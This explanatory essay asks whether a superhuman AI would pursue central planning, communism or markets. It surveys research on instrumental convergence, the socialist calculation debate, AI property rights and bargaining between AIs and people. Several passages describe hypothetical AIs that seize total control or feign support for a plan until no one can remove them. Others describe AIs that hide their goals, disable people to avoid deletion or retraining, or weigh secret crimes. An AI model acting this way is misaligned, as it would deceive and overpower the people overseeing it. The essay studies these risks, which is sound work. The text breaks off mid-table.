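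Gallow does find that, with more options or several rounds of choice, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources or even to stay alive. An agent that can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and that gets the same choice again each time it survives, may well be inclined to play, because playing leads to more choices.

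In the comments under Gallow's draft, one reader objected that comparing two complete plans reveals little about the first step of the best plan. Suppose an agent can take prize A today, or wait and take its favourite of B, C and D tomorrow. If its desires are random, it prefers A to each of the others half the time. But A is the best of the four only a quarter of the time, so three agents out of four will wait. The reader thought that improving technology or gathering resources would work like waiting, because it makes all the agent's later actions more effective. Gallow replied that such plans might also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and was unsure which effect would be stronger.

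The reader seems to be right about how convergence would happen. A planned economy would be a convergent means if running one made an AI's later actions more effective for most goals. But whether it would depends on how well planning works, and reasoning about random desires can't settle that.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion about power in general. He measures an agent's power by which outcomes it can bring about and with what probabilities. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it, and is almost certain to choose it if it improves on the other in every direction.

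However, most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. With four possible outcomes, for example, one position might let an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of the disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because it gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 rather than 1/3.

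Political institutions differ in much the same way. A constitution with many vetoes is good at blocking disasters, while a central planner is good at pushing through one particular result. An AI whose goals are easily satisfied might prefer the constitution, but one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would prefer the central planner.

Tarsney thinks that these complications matter less if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost every goal. In a world of many powerful parties, where grabbing power is risky, the convergence thesis predicts much less. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anything the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict starts when they want different things and won't give way.

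### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

The models also don't show that an agent will do what would help it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents reach many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

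The argument for communism requires something close to the third claim, since taking all the world's productive property from its owners is like bank robbery on a much larger scale. That claim would follow for an AI that cared only about paperclips, but not for one that also cares, even imperfectly, about honesty, people's consent or the law.

Thorstad doubts that developers would produce an AI with such a narrow goal by accident, partly because language models understand that instructions have unstated limits. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more powerful agent would do, but it counts against treating the single-minded paperclip maker as the normal case.

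### Total control without communism

If the argument leads anywhere, it leads to control by the AI, and totalitarianism is a better name for that than communism. Eckersley's "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that a powerful agent will almost always set out to disempower everyone else if it has no doubt about its objective, always prefers more of what it aims at, and is never finished. The exceptions are objectives very finely tuned to preserve all other agents, and Eckersley isn't sure that such tuning is possible.

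This can happen with any of the goals in the table. An AI that aimed to protect property rights, and could never make property safe enough, might abolish elections because voters can raise taxes. The result would be a totalitarian state in which every shop and factory was still privately owned.

Eckersley blames certainty, because people who are sure how events should unfold are less willing to tolerate disagreement, and totalitarian movements have often relied on that kind of confidence. Eckersley's second conjecture is therefore that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will leave others alone unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley proves neither conjecture, and the second looks weaker. An agent that expects to find out later what it should want has a reason to keep its options open, and controlling resources is a good way to do so.

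The other name is "singleton", which Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control the major features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

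Bostrom's main reason for favouring a singleton resembles the third step of the argument for communism. He argues that separate powers may be unable to avoid arms races, or a scramble for space that uses up the resources everyone is competing for, and that a single agency could prevent both. But that agency wouldn't need to plan anyone's production. Bostrom describes a machine that people would hardly notice in daily life, because it would only guarantee security and a few other background conditions. Under it, people could trade, found companies or live in communes.

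A singleton is compatible with every system of ownership, so an AI that became one would have to choose among them according to its goals. If it chose badly, little would correct the mistake, because it would have no rivals. A country with a ruinous economic system, by contrast, loses people to its neighbours and eventually falls behind them.

### Campaigning for the planner's seat

The AI discussed so far is strong enough to take what it wants. A weaker AI would need people to hand over control, and might then find communist ideas useful. If a central plan is too complicated for people to work out or check, whoever runs the calculations makes many of the real decisions. An AI that expected to get that job might campaign for central planning, whatever its final goal.

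Suppose a paperclip maker can buy 10 tonnes of steel a day on the market. As the central planner it could divert 80 tonnes a day to paperclips, but under another planner it would get only 2. If q is its chance of becoming the planner, it can expect 80q + 2(1 − q) tonnes a day under central planning. This is more than 10 when q is above about 0.1, so it would support central planning at those odds, ignoring the resources it would spend campaigning.

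This support is tactical, because it depends on who the planner is. If the planner were an elected council that did its own calculations, q would be zero and the paperclip maker would defend markets instead. A sincere communist would welcome the council, and would object to any planner, human or machine, that ignored people's needs. The paperclip maker would also praise free enterprise if it expected to run the largest company, or hereditary monarchy if it could influence the king.

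Tactical support also lasts only as long as it is useful. Bostrom describes an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people because that helps it calculate more. It stops cooperating as soon as it expects to calculate more by destroying humanity. Similarly, an AI that became the planner by promising distribution by need would have no reason to keep the promise once nobody could remove it from the job.

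It would be hard to catch such an AI by asking what it believes, because it would know how a sincere communist answers and could say that it welcomes the elected council. Its behaviour would be more informative, for instance whether it helped people check the plan and replace the planner when it could have avoided both. As noted earlier in the discussion of bargaining, an AI whose goals others can inspect might really change them to win trust, and its support would then no longer be tactical. But an AI that can only make speeches has to persuade people to make it the planner, and they have little reason to do so unless they think it would plan better than markets do.

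## Could a superhuman planner do without markets?

In the socialist calculation debate, economists have argued for more than a century about whether any planner could do better than markets. Most of the arguments are older than computers but apply fairly well to AI. A planner without markets has to compute a plan, obtain the facts that go into it, and discover things nobody knows yet. Superhuman intelligence would help with all three, though probably not equally.

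### Mises, Hayek and Lange

The debate began with the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Mises granted that planners could mean well and know exactly which consumer goods people needed most, and that people could swap their rations, so that cigars would have a price in cigarettes. But if the state owned all the coal, steel and machine tools, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. Mises's example was a new railway, which makes it cheaper to transport goods but takes labour, iron, coal and machines to build. With prices, a company can compare the savings and the costs in money. Without them, Mises thought, the planners would have only lists of hours and tonnes, with no common unit for comparing them.

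Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the problem from prices to knowledge. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind knew all the facts about resources, production methods and preferences, but no mind does. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows which machine is idle. Much of this knowledge never reaches a planning office, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people act on such knowledge without passing it on. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them need to know why.

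In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. By the time he wrote *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he thought even this was unnecessary, because planners could put the equations of supply and demand into a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age" and said it was slow and caused business cycles. He would still have kept some markets, because he expected some problems to be too large for any computer and saw no point in replacing the existing markets for consumer goods.

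### A plan for bread and machines

A miniature economy shows how much a computer can do here. It makes only bread and machines. A unit of bread takes 1 unit of labour and 2 of energy, and a machine takes 2 units of labour and 1 of energy. There are 100 units of labour and 110 of energy. If x is the amount of bread and y the number of machines, any plan has to satisfy

x + 2y ≤ 100 (labour)

2x + y ≤ 110 (energy)

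Many plans stay within the resource limits. To choose between them, the planner needs weights for how much each product counts. If bread and machines count equally, the planner maximises x + y. The best plan uses up both resources and makes 40 units of bread and 30 machines, for a total value of 70. Problems of this form belong to linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for planning production.

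The solution also yields prices. The shadow price of a resource is how much the plan's total value would rise if one more unit of it were available. With 101 units of labour instead of 100, the best plan has a value of 70⅓, so the shadow price of labour is 1/3. The shadow price of energy is 1/3 too. Other weights give other plans and other prices:

| Weights (bread : machines) | Best plan | Shadow price of labour | Shadow price of energy |
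|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 40 bread, 30 machines | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 : 1 | 55 bread, no machines | 0 | 3/2 |
| 1 : 3 | No bread, 50 machines | 3/2 | 0 |

A shadow price of 0 means some of the resource is left over. When the economy makes only bread, it runs out of energy with 45 units of labour still unused, so extra labour would produce no more bread.

Suppose a baker now invents an oven that needs 2 units of labour but only half a unit of energy for each unit of bread. With equal weights, labour and energy each have a price of 1/3, so the inputs for a unit of bread are worth 2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6. The bread counts for 1, so the oven is worth using. The baker can work this out from the two prices without seeing the rest of the plan, even though nobody has ever bought or sold labour or energy.

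So Mises was wrong to think that only a market could supply such prices. He allowed that planners might value an input by asking what they would lose without it, which is more or less what a shadow price measures, but he denied that they could express these values in one unit. In the example they can, because everything is in units of the plan's total value. Hayek was closer to the truth when he said that even a single all-knowing mind would have to attach a number to each scarce resource. A superintelligence would need prices, as the subtitle of Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* says ("Even superintelligence needs a price"), but it could calculate them itself.

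The planner could not calculate the weights from the same data. Even with a faster computer, the figures for labour and energy would not show how much bread a machine is worth. Everything else depends on the weights. At 1:3, the new oven would use up 3 units of value to make bread worth only 1, so the same invention would waste labour.

Kantorovich sometimes avoided choosing weights by fixing the proportions of the goods in advance and producing as much as possible in those proportions. But someone then has to choose the proportions, as Shalizi (2012) points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. Lange also said that planners had to set an objective before they could calculate shadow prices, and he suggested the fastest growth of national income. People who care about leisure or clean rivers might reject that goal.

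### Could anyone compute the plan?

Shalizi starts from an estimate that the Soviet economy had 12 million products in 1983, counting each type of ball bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a linear problem of that size in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in different places as different goods. With only a thousand places, the plan has to set 12 billion quantities.

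The best general methods for calculating a plan take time roughly proportional to the number of quantities raised to the power of 3.5. With a thousand times as many quantities, a calculation that took one second would take about a thousand years. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time with these methods, and calculating only the prices is no easier than calculating the plan. Soviet economists knew the problem. According to a foreword to a later edition of Mises's essay, Nikolai Fedorenko joked that even with computers, a detailed plan for a single year would take 30,000 years to finish.

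The computer scientist Paul Cockshott is much more optimistic. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) reports his projection that a supercomputer could produce a five-year plan for an economy of 200 million products in 22 minutes. His method's running time seems to grow only slightly faster than the number of products, but he had tested it only on small artificial economies.

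In a follow-up post, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi examined an earlier version of Cockshott's method, from 1990, and found that it only added up the resources that a given list of products would require. It was fast because it did not choose what to make or how to make it. That criticism does not automatically apply to the newer method, but it shows that a running time means little without knowing which problem the computer solved.

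Real production is also harder to plan than the example suggests, because the example has no fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, fuel and a runway however few passengers are on board, and a planner can't schedule half a flight. No general method finds the best plan quickly when there are many costs like this.

Even so, computation looks like the planner's smallest problem. Shalizi says that the difficulty is one of scale rather than principle, and we can infer little from the limits of 2012 hardware about a far more capable machine. The machine would also only have to do better than markets, which don't find the perfect plan either.

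A superhuman planner might end up with something like a market anyway. It could speed up the calculation by dividing the economy among many processors, each of which plans its own part and largely ignores the others. Shalizi notes that each processor would then resemble a firm, and that the processors would need signals like prices to coordinate.

### Could the planner get the facts?

In the miniature economy, suppose the planner calculates correctly but doesn't know that the machine shop is in poor repair, so a machine takes 3 units of labour instead of 2. The plan for 40 units of bread and 30 machines would then need 130 units of labour, and there are only 100. If the bakery takes its share first, the shop can make just 20 machines, and the total value is 60. A planner who knew the true figure would have ordered 46 units of bread and 18 machines, for a total of 64.

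The people in the shop know the right figure, but they may not want to share it. If a machine takes 2 units of labour and the manager reports 3, the planner orders only 18 machines and allows 54 units of labour for work that needs 36. The manager gets an easy target, and the plan wastes 18 units of labour. Shalizi thinks there is no good mathematical way to deal with such lies.

AI could deal with some of them without mathematics, by measuring what happens in the shop instead of asking the manager. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues more broadly that AI turns local knowledge into data. It makes old records searchable, learns experts' tricks from recordings of their work, and finds patterns that no person could. Hayek's argument relied on tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words, staying with the people who had it. A shopkeeper used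 to know better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream. Now executives at Walmart's headquarters may know it from the sales data.

Karadimas (2023) doubts that this goes far enough, because much local knowledge is available only to the people directly involved, and even very large datasets don't capture it. The objection seems weak for facts about factories, where a planner can install more sensors, but it is stronger for what people want. Hayek wrote of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", and many people don't know what they would give up for a bigger flat until they have to choose.

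Dapprich and Greenwood describe a way to let consumers choose. Each person receives tokens to spend on consumer goods, and the shop cancels the tokens instead of passing them on. If bread runs short, its token price goes up, and if it piles up unsold, the price goes down. The planner then compares this price with the cost of bread in shadow prices. If the token price is relatively higher than the cost, the planner orders more bread, and if it is lower, the planner orders less. Machine-learning forecasts could help where tastes are changing. The weights the planner gives to different goods would then come from what people buy, so the planner would not have to guess them.

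Exchanging tokens for goods answers much of Hayek's objection, but it keeps something very like a shop. Shalizi can't see why such an exchange wouldn't be a market. The scheme would still be a large change from capitalism, since nobody would own or trade the steelworks. It also falls short of distribution by need, because someone with few tokens and a large family can't buy enough bread. Someone has to decide how many tokens each person gets before the planner can infer any weights from how people spend them.

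Dapprich and Greenwood also admit that the planning model they favour, which Dapprich developed, sets totals for whole sectors, not for particular firms and places. Hayek was concerned with that missing detail. They suggest that people on the spot could supply it by combining what they know with the shadow prices, as the baker did with the oven. That seems plausible, provided those people have an incentive to do so.

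### Could it discover what nobody knows?

A planner could include the baker's oven only after somebody had thought of it. Boettke and Candela (2023) emphasise this obstacle most in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*. They ask whether planning with modern computers could achieve socialist aims, leaving aside whether those aims are good. They argue that it could not, because computation cannot replace the discoveries that people make by competing in a market. Engineers can list many technically possible ways to make something, but in Boettke and Candela's view, only buying, selling, profit and loss reveal which of them are worth using.

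Dapprich and Greenwood reply that optimisation can do this sorting. A planner can list many possible methods, good and bad, and calculate which are worth using. Inventors can then use the shadow prices to see which resources are most valuable to save, much as entrepreneurs use market prices.

The reply works for methods already on the list but is less convincing about how new ones would be added. Owners lose money on bad ideas and may get rich from good ones, so they have reason to look for ideas and to be careful with them. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest that a collectively owned enterprise could reward people with extra consumer goods, but they don't describe institutions that would make innovation happen. They expect the debate to focus more on incentives as computers improve.

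Some critics think that AI cannot fill this gap at all. Martinelli argues in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (2024) that abolishing the market also abolishes entrepreneurs, and that neither AI nor careful planning can recreate what they do. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* (2026) applies the argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. On this view, these models learn from data that a market economy has produced, so they can compress what people have already found out and choose well among known possibilities, but they cannot add new ones as entrepreneurs do. The paper also holds that data from an economy without markets would lack opportunity costs (the value of what each resource could have produced elsewhere), because only competitive bidding reveals them.

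That last claim is too strong. The shadow price of 1/3 for labour is an opportunity cost calculated without any bidding. The claim holds only where the weights or the available methods are unknown. The paper also analyses 127 AI companies to find out what helps such firms survive, but all of them operated in a market, so their survival is poor evidence about an economy without one.

A bigger problem is that these objections assume a planner that only calculates. MP asked about a machine smarter than any human, which could presumably invent the oven itself, build ten versions and keep the best. But it couldn't work out by thinking alone how people will use a product that doesn't exist yet, because the users don't know either. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* describes AI itself as a technology whose uses people discover only after its release. The planner would therefore have to try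 products out on the public, as companies do.

In a market, the hundredth investor can still fund a good idea that ninety-nine others have rejected. This advantage doesn't depend on anyone being clever. When a single planner controls all the resources and rejects a good idea, nobody else can fund it and prove the planner wrong. The planner could guard against this by giving people resources to spend on ideas it considers bad. That might work well, but the more it gave away, the less of the economy it would plan.

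### Who should own the oven?

AI could centralise decisions even if every market survived. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig study this with a model of a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two branches of a café chain. Each branch has an oven, owned by either its manager or headquarters. All three parties put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as getting to know the neighbourhood's tastes. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could have joined.

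Ownership matters because it determines what each of the three could do if they fell out. A manager who owns the oven could carry on alone, so effort put into the café would never be entirely lost. A manager without an oven couldn't, and so has less reason to try hard. But a headquarters that owns both ovens can coordinate the branches, which may make everyone's effort more productive.

The balance depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces, working with headquarters, when headquarters has both ovens and not just one. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the one-oven output that the manager could produce alone. The Shapley value gives a weight of 1/6 to what a manager and headquarters can do as a pair and 1/2 to what the manager can do alone. Leaving out the part that is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive is λ/6 if headquarters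 owns the ovens and 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. The first is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters never puts in less effort when it owns more, so central ownership is more productive whenever this condition holds. For example, if a manager alone could produce 20% as much, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

The model represents Hayek's argument as knowledge that headquarters cannot acquire. Suppose an oven is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and that knowledge stays in the manager's head. If only one manager cooperates, headquarters can't use the other branch's oven, so owning both brings no extra gain. It is then better for the managers to own the ovens. The first channel through which AI favours the centre is by turning the managers' knowledge into data, which headquarters can take over along with the ovens. The condition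 λ > 1 + 3α then applies again.

The other channel is the capacity to process information. If a chain has N similar branches and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 21 branches, α = 0.2 and a headquarters that can follow 7 branches, λ has to be above 3.66. If AI allows headquarters to follow all 21, any λ above 1.22 is enough.

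The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of all three. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. The figures fit the prediction, but most of the change came before modern AI, and chains also grow for reasons that have little to do with computers.

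In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks that the opposite could happen just as easily. Much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for instance, is at headquarters, while local managers often follow a manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable, a café owner can forecast demand without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can decentralise in this way, though they expect coordination to win where branches depend heavily on one another. Both sides cite a prediction by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that there will be billion-dollar companies with only one person in them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as centralisation because one person decides everything, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralisation because one person no longer needs a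 corporation.

In a footnote, Goldfarb also questions whether this model supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. By the same logic, he says, a decentralising AI would herald a new age of democratic capitalism. He is right to be wary, because the café chain still buys flour at market prices and competes with other chains. The model is about how big firms will get, not whether an economy can do without prices.

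*The People's Republic of Walmart*, by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, argues in a passage that Econlib quotes that Walmart already plans millions of products successfully, contrary to what Mises and Hayek led people to expect. Walmart's success is good evidence that large plans are workable. But Mises had already addressed a similar case in 1920, when he said that nationalised firms could keep proper accounts because each was a "socialistic oasis" in a society that still used market prices. Walmart can also look up market prices, such as the price of a lorry, whereas a planner of the whole world would have to calculate them.

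### Who gains if planning works?

The legal scholar Feng Xiang expects AI to come close to overcoming all three obstacles, and draws a communist conclusion. In *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, Feng writes that AI can manage complex systems through constant feedback and so offers the first real alternative to market signals. Feng expects AI to put most people out of work and enrich a few "AI oligarchs" if it is left in private hands, and therefore wants the state to own it. Feng thinks China's socialist market economy could then lead the way to a planned economy that works and shares its wealth fairly.

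The argument about oligarchs doesn't depend on planning. If a handful of people stood to own all the productive machines, there would be a case for public ownership even in a market economy. But Feng doesn't explain why the officials in charge of the AI would share the proceeds, and state ownership counts as common ownership only if the public controls the state.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing in Project Syndicate in 2023, objects to "AI socialism" mainly because a central authority could abuse its power. He doubts that AI could handle the kind of knowledge Hayek had in mind, but he would worry about a central authority even if it could. Stalin starved five million Ukrainians in the 1930s by using what he knew to take as much grain as possible, not by miscalculating, and a better computer would have helped him take more. Acemoglu is nearly as worried about private companies that gather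 everyone's information, and he wants regulation to keep economic decisions dispersed.

Stalin's grain also shows why an AI that could plan well wouldn't necessarily be communist. Hayek's obstacles limited planners of all kinds, including dictators, who couldn't find out what every farm was hiding, and large companies, which lost touch with their branches as they grew. An AI that removed these obstacles would help all of them. It would also help its owner, who could use it to run firms better than their present owners and buy them up one by one.

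A council, a general and a monopoly could all use the program that planned the bread and machines. A council that prioritised feeding people might weight bread over machines by 3:1 and get 55 units of bread. A general who wanted tanks could reverse the weights and get 50 machines and no bread. A monopoly could use the same weights as the general if its customers paid three times as much for a machine as for a unit of bread. It would then leave hungry people unfed, even though it meant them no harm.

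## Could private property and trade serve an AI better?

The council, the general and the monopoly each had a whole economy to plan. An AI that doesn't control the world's resources will need steel, electricity and computers that belong to others, whatever its goals, and buying them may work better than taking them. If it tries to take them, the owners will resist, the fighting will destroy some of what it wanted, and it may lose. Owners who are paid will hand them over and be glad to sell more next year. But trade is risky unless buyers can keep what they buy and make sellers keep their promises. So almost any AI would have reason to support property, contracts and courts, and a libertarian could turn the instrumental argument for communism around and claim that instrumental convergence favours markets.

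The argument supports something narrower than capitalism. The AI needs its property to be secure and its trading partners to keep their promises, but it could buy steel from a workers' cooperative or a state steelworks as easily as from a private company. The argument conflicts with communism in one respect, since an AI that owns computers and factories is a private owner of means of production.

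### Law without shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argued that people worry too much about giving future robots the right values. Someone who had to move abroad would want a country where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap and the law kept thieves in check. They wouldn't choose it by how its people answered a survey on values. Hanson thinks we should judge robots in much the same way. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, we will be more like pensioners choosing where to retire, with few skills to sell but savings we need our neighbours to respect.

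In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who differ greatly. These people only need to know what behaviour to expect from each other and to speak languages they can translate. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants prime numbers could live peacefully beside one that wants paperclips.

It is less obvious why powerful robots would keep respecting the pensioners' savings. Hanson argues in *Chalmers Reply #2* that breaking old contracts could unravel the practice of keeping contracts, on which the robots' own society would depend. A LessWrong post, *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, explains in more detail how this might work, describing law as a commitment by a large majority to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a new majority without being reported, and everyone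 they approach has a reason to report them. The recruits also have to consider that they might be the next victims after a successful robbery. Neither deterrent depends on kindness, so both could work among machines.

The same post points out that this protection fails against an agent more powerful than everyone else combined, because such an agent needs no allies. A sharp line between humans and robots would also be dangerous, because each robot could guess which side the others would take, and none would expect to be the next victim. The post therefore favours many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under one law.

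A commenter on Hanson's original post objected that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the powerful from cheating, so the law must also prevent power from becoming too centralised. That seems right, and it is a problem for libertarians, because an AI that is very good at trading could end up owning nearly everything without breaking any contracts.

### Giving AIs something to lose

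AIs can't own anything at present. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this makes conflict between AIs and people more likely. The law treats an AI as its developer's property, so a company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals can legally delete or retrain it, and has good commercial reasons to. The AI then has a reason to disable people before they can stop it.

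Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

A legal right not to be deleted might not help much. Any gain to AIs would be a loss to people, so AIs would expect people to withdraw the right eventually. Contracts, however, benefit both sides. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

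Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. The case for these rights is economic and doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves or to keep secrets, because an AI's power might then grow too quickly or without anyone noticing.

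The figure of 1,667 exchanges holds only if distant gains count as much as immediate ones. If each exchange counted for just 0.1% less than the one before, trading forever would be worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking would still be worth more. This doesn't refute Salib and Goldstein, who chose their numbers for illustration, but it shows that peace depends on how much trade is worth and how long both sides expect it to last. Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights could also help with this problem by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

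People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone less skilled than yourself. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she hires an accountant for $300. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because this would free its computing time for finding primes.

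This works only if the workers don't use up whatever the AI is shortest of. An AI short of computer chips might hire people, since they can live without chips. But people need energy, so an AI short of energy might prefer to let them "starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it. Comparative advantage also shows only that trading is better than leaving each other alone. The lawyer might gain more by stealing the accountant's savings, but the law or her conscience stops her.

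Barnett (2024) makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, with more emphasis on honesty. An AI has a reason to hide its goals if it expects people to shut it down when they discover them. If an AI of roughly human ability wanted paperclips and could own property, it could earn money and buy them openly. Theft or fraud would put its ability to do this at risk.

One commenter compared this to preventing burglary by giving burglars the money. Whatever the law allows, an AI may gain more by secretly breaking it. A paperclip maker with property can make more paperclips than one without, and one that also commits profitable crimes can make more still. In the commenter's example, an AI could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. If the courts would then confiscate everything it owns, its expected wealth after the crime is 0.6 × 2 =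 1.2 times what it has now. The crime lowers its expected wealth only if the chance of getting caught is above 50%.

So the commenter is right that property doesn't remove the temptation. But an AI with property, unlike one that owns nothing, can be threatened with confiscation, and that threat is serious if people are good at detecting crimes. Barnett's recommendation to combine legal freedoms with some controls fits this calculation.

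### When is a deal better than a fight?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) offers a more general way to compare trading with taking. He asked why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and both sides could avoid the costs by agreeing beforehand on a division that reflects their strength.

Suppose an AI and everyone else dispute 100 tonnes of steel. The AI would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would use up the equivalent of 10 tonnes on each side. The AI can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 tonnes from fighting, and the others can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 tonnes. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 tonnes leaves both sides at least as well off as a fight would. The range is 20 tonnes wide because fighting would use up the equivalent of 20 tonnes in total.

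If the AI would win with probability 0.99 and each side lost only 1 tonne by fighting, the AI would expect 98 tonnes from fighting and the others nothing. Both sides would still prefer some peaceful splits to fighting, but all of these give the AI between 98 and 100 tonnes. Even if a court enforced a contract for such a split, the others would have secure property rights to at most 2 tonnes. Barnett's critic made this point about Fearon's argument, adding that a "negotiated solution" between a strong party and a weak one may be extortion.

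Fearon gives two main reasons why rational parties may fight even though a deal exists. One is that each side has private information about its strength and reasons to misrepresent it. If the AI thinks its chance of winning is 0.9 while the others still think it is 0.6, it will demand at least 80 tonnes and they will offer at most 70. The AI could try to convince them by describing its weapons, but they know a weaker AI would claim to have the same weapons. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein expects this to be a particular problem with AIs, because their abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war with one before.

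The other reason is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. This also explains many disputes over things that seem impossible to divide, such as a throne or the job of central planner. The rivals could take turns or draw lots, but whoever got the job first might refuse to give it up. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible stakes are commitment problems of this kind.

### Promises from an agent that is getting stronger

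Commitment is hardest when one side's power is growing. Suppose 100 tonnes of steel arrive every year for ten years, and the winner of a fight gets all the steel from then on. If they fought this year, the AI would have a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 tonnes by fighting. From next year, the AI would have a 99% chance of winning, and each side would lose 1 tonne.

If they fight now, the AI can expect 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590 tonnes and the others 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. Both would do better if they kept to a deal to split every delivery 60:40, which would give the AI 600 tonnes and the others 400. But the others can't trust the AI to keep to it. Next year, with 900 tonnes still to come, the AI could expect 0.99 × 900 − 1 = 890 from fighting, so it would not settle for less. That would leave the others at most 10 tonnes. Even if the AI gave them all of this year's delivery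 in compensation, they would get only 110 tonnes in total, less than the 390 they can expect from fighting now, so they attack.

The AI would gain from being able to commit itself to a promise. A court could hold it to one, but only if the court would still have enough force to defeat the AI next year. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, which would keep the AI's chance of winning near 0.6 and make the 60:40 promise believable. An AI might even agree to a cap for that reason. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies similar reasoning to countries and describes a significant risk that some will attack a rival before it develops superintelligence.

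### Merging instead of trading

AIs might have a way to keep promises that people and countries lack. Two of them could build a single successor that pursues a compromise between their goals, hand everything over to it and shut themselves down, so neither would be left to break the agreement. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* says AIs might bargain over, among other things, the "model spec" of a jointly trained successor, the document that describes how it should behave. The AIs would need to check that the successor had the agreed goals, perhaps with tools for inspecting its internal workings.

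The simplest compromise is a weighted sum of the two utility functions. Suppose a paperclip maker and a staple maker build a successor to run three steelworks, each of which can make either product:

| Steelworks | Tonnes of paperclips a day | Or tonnes of staples a day |
|---|---|---|
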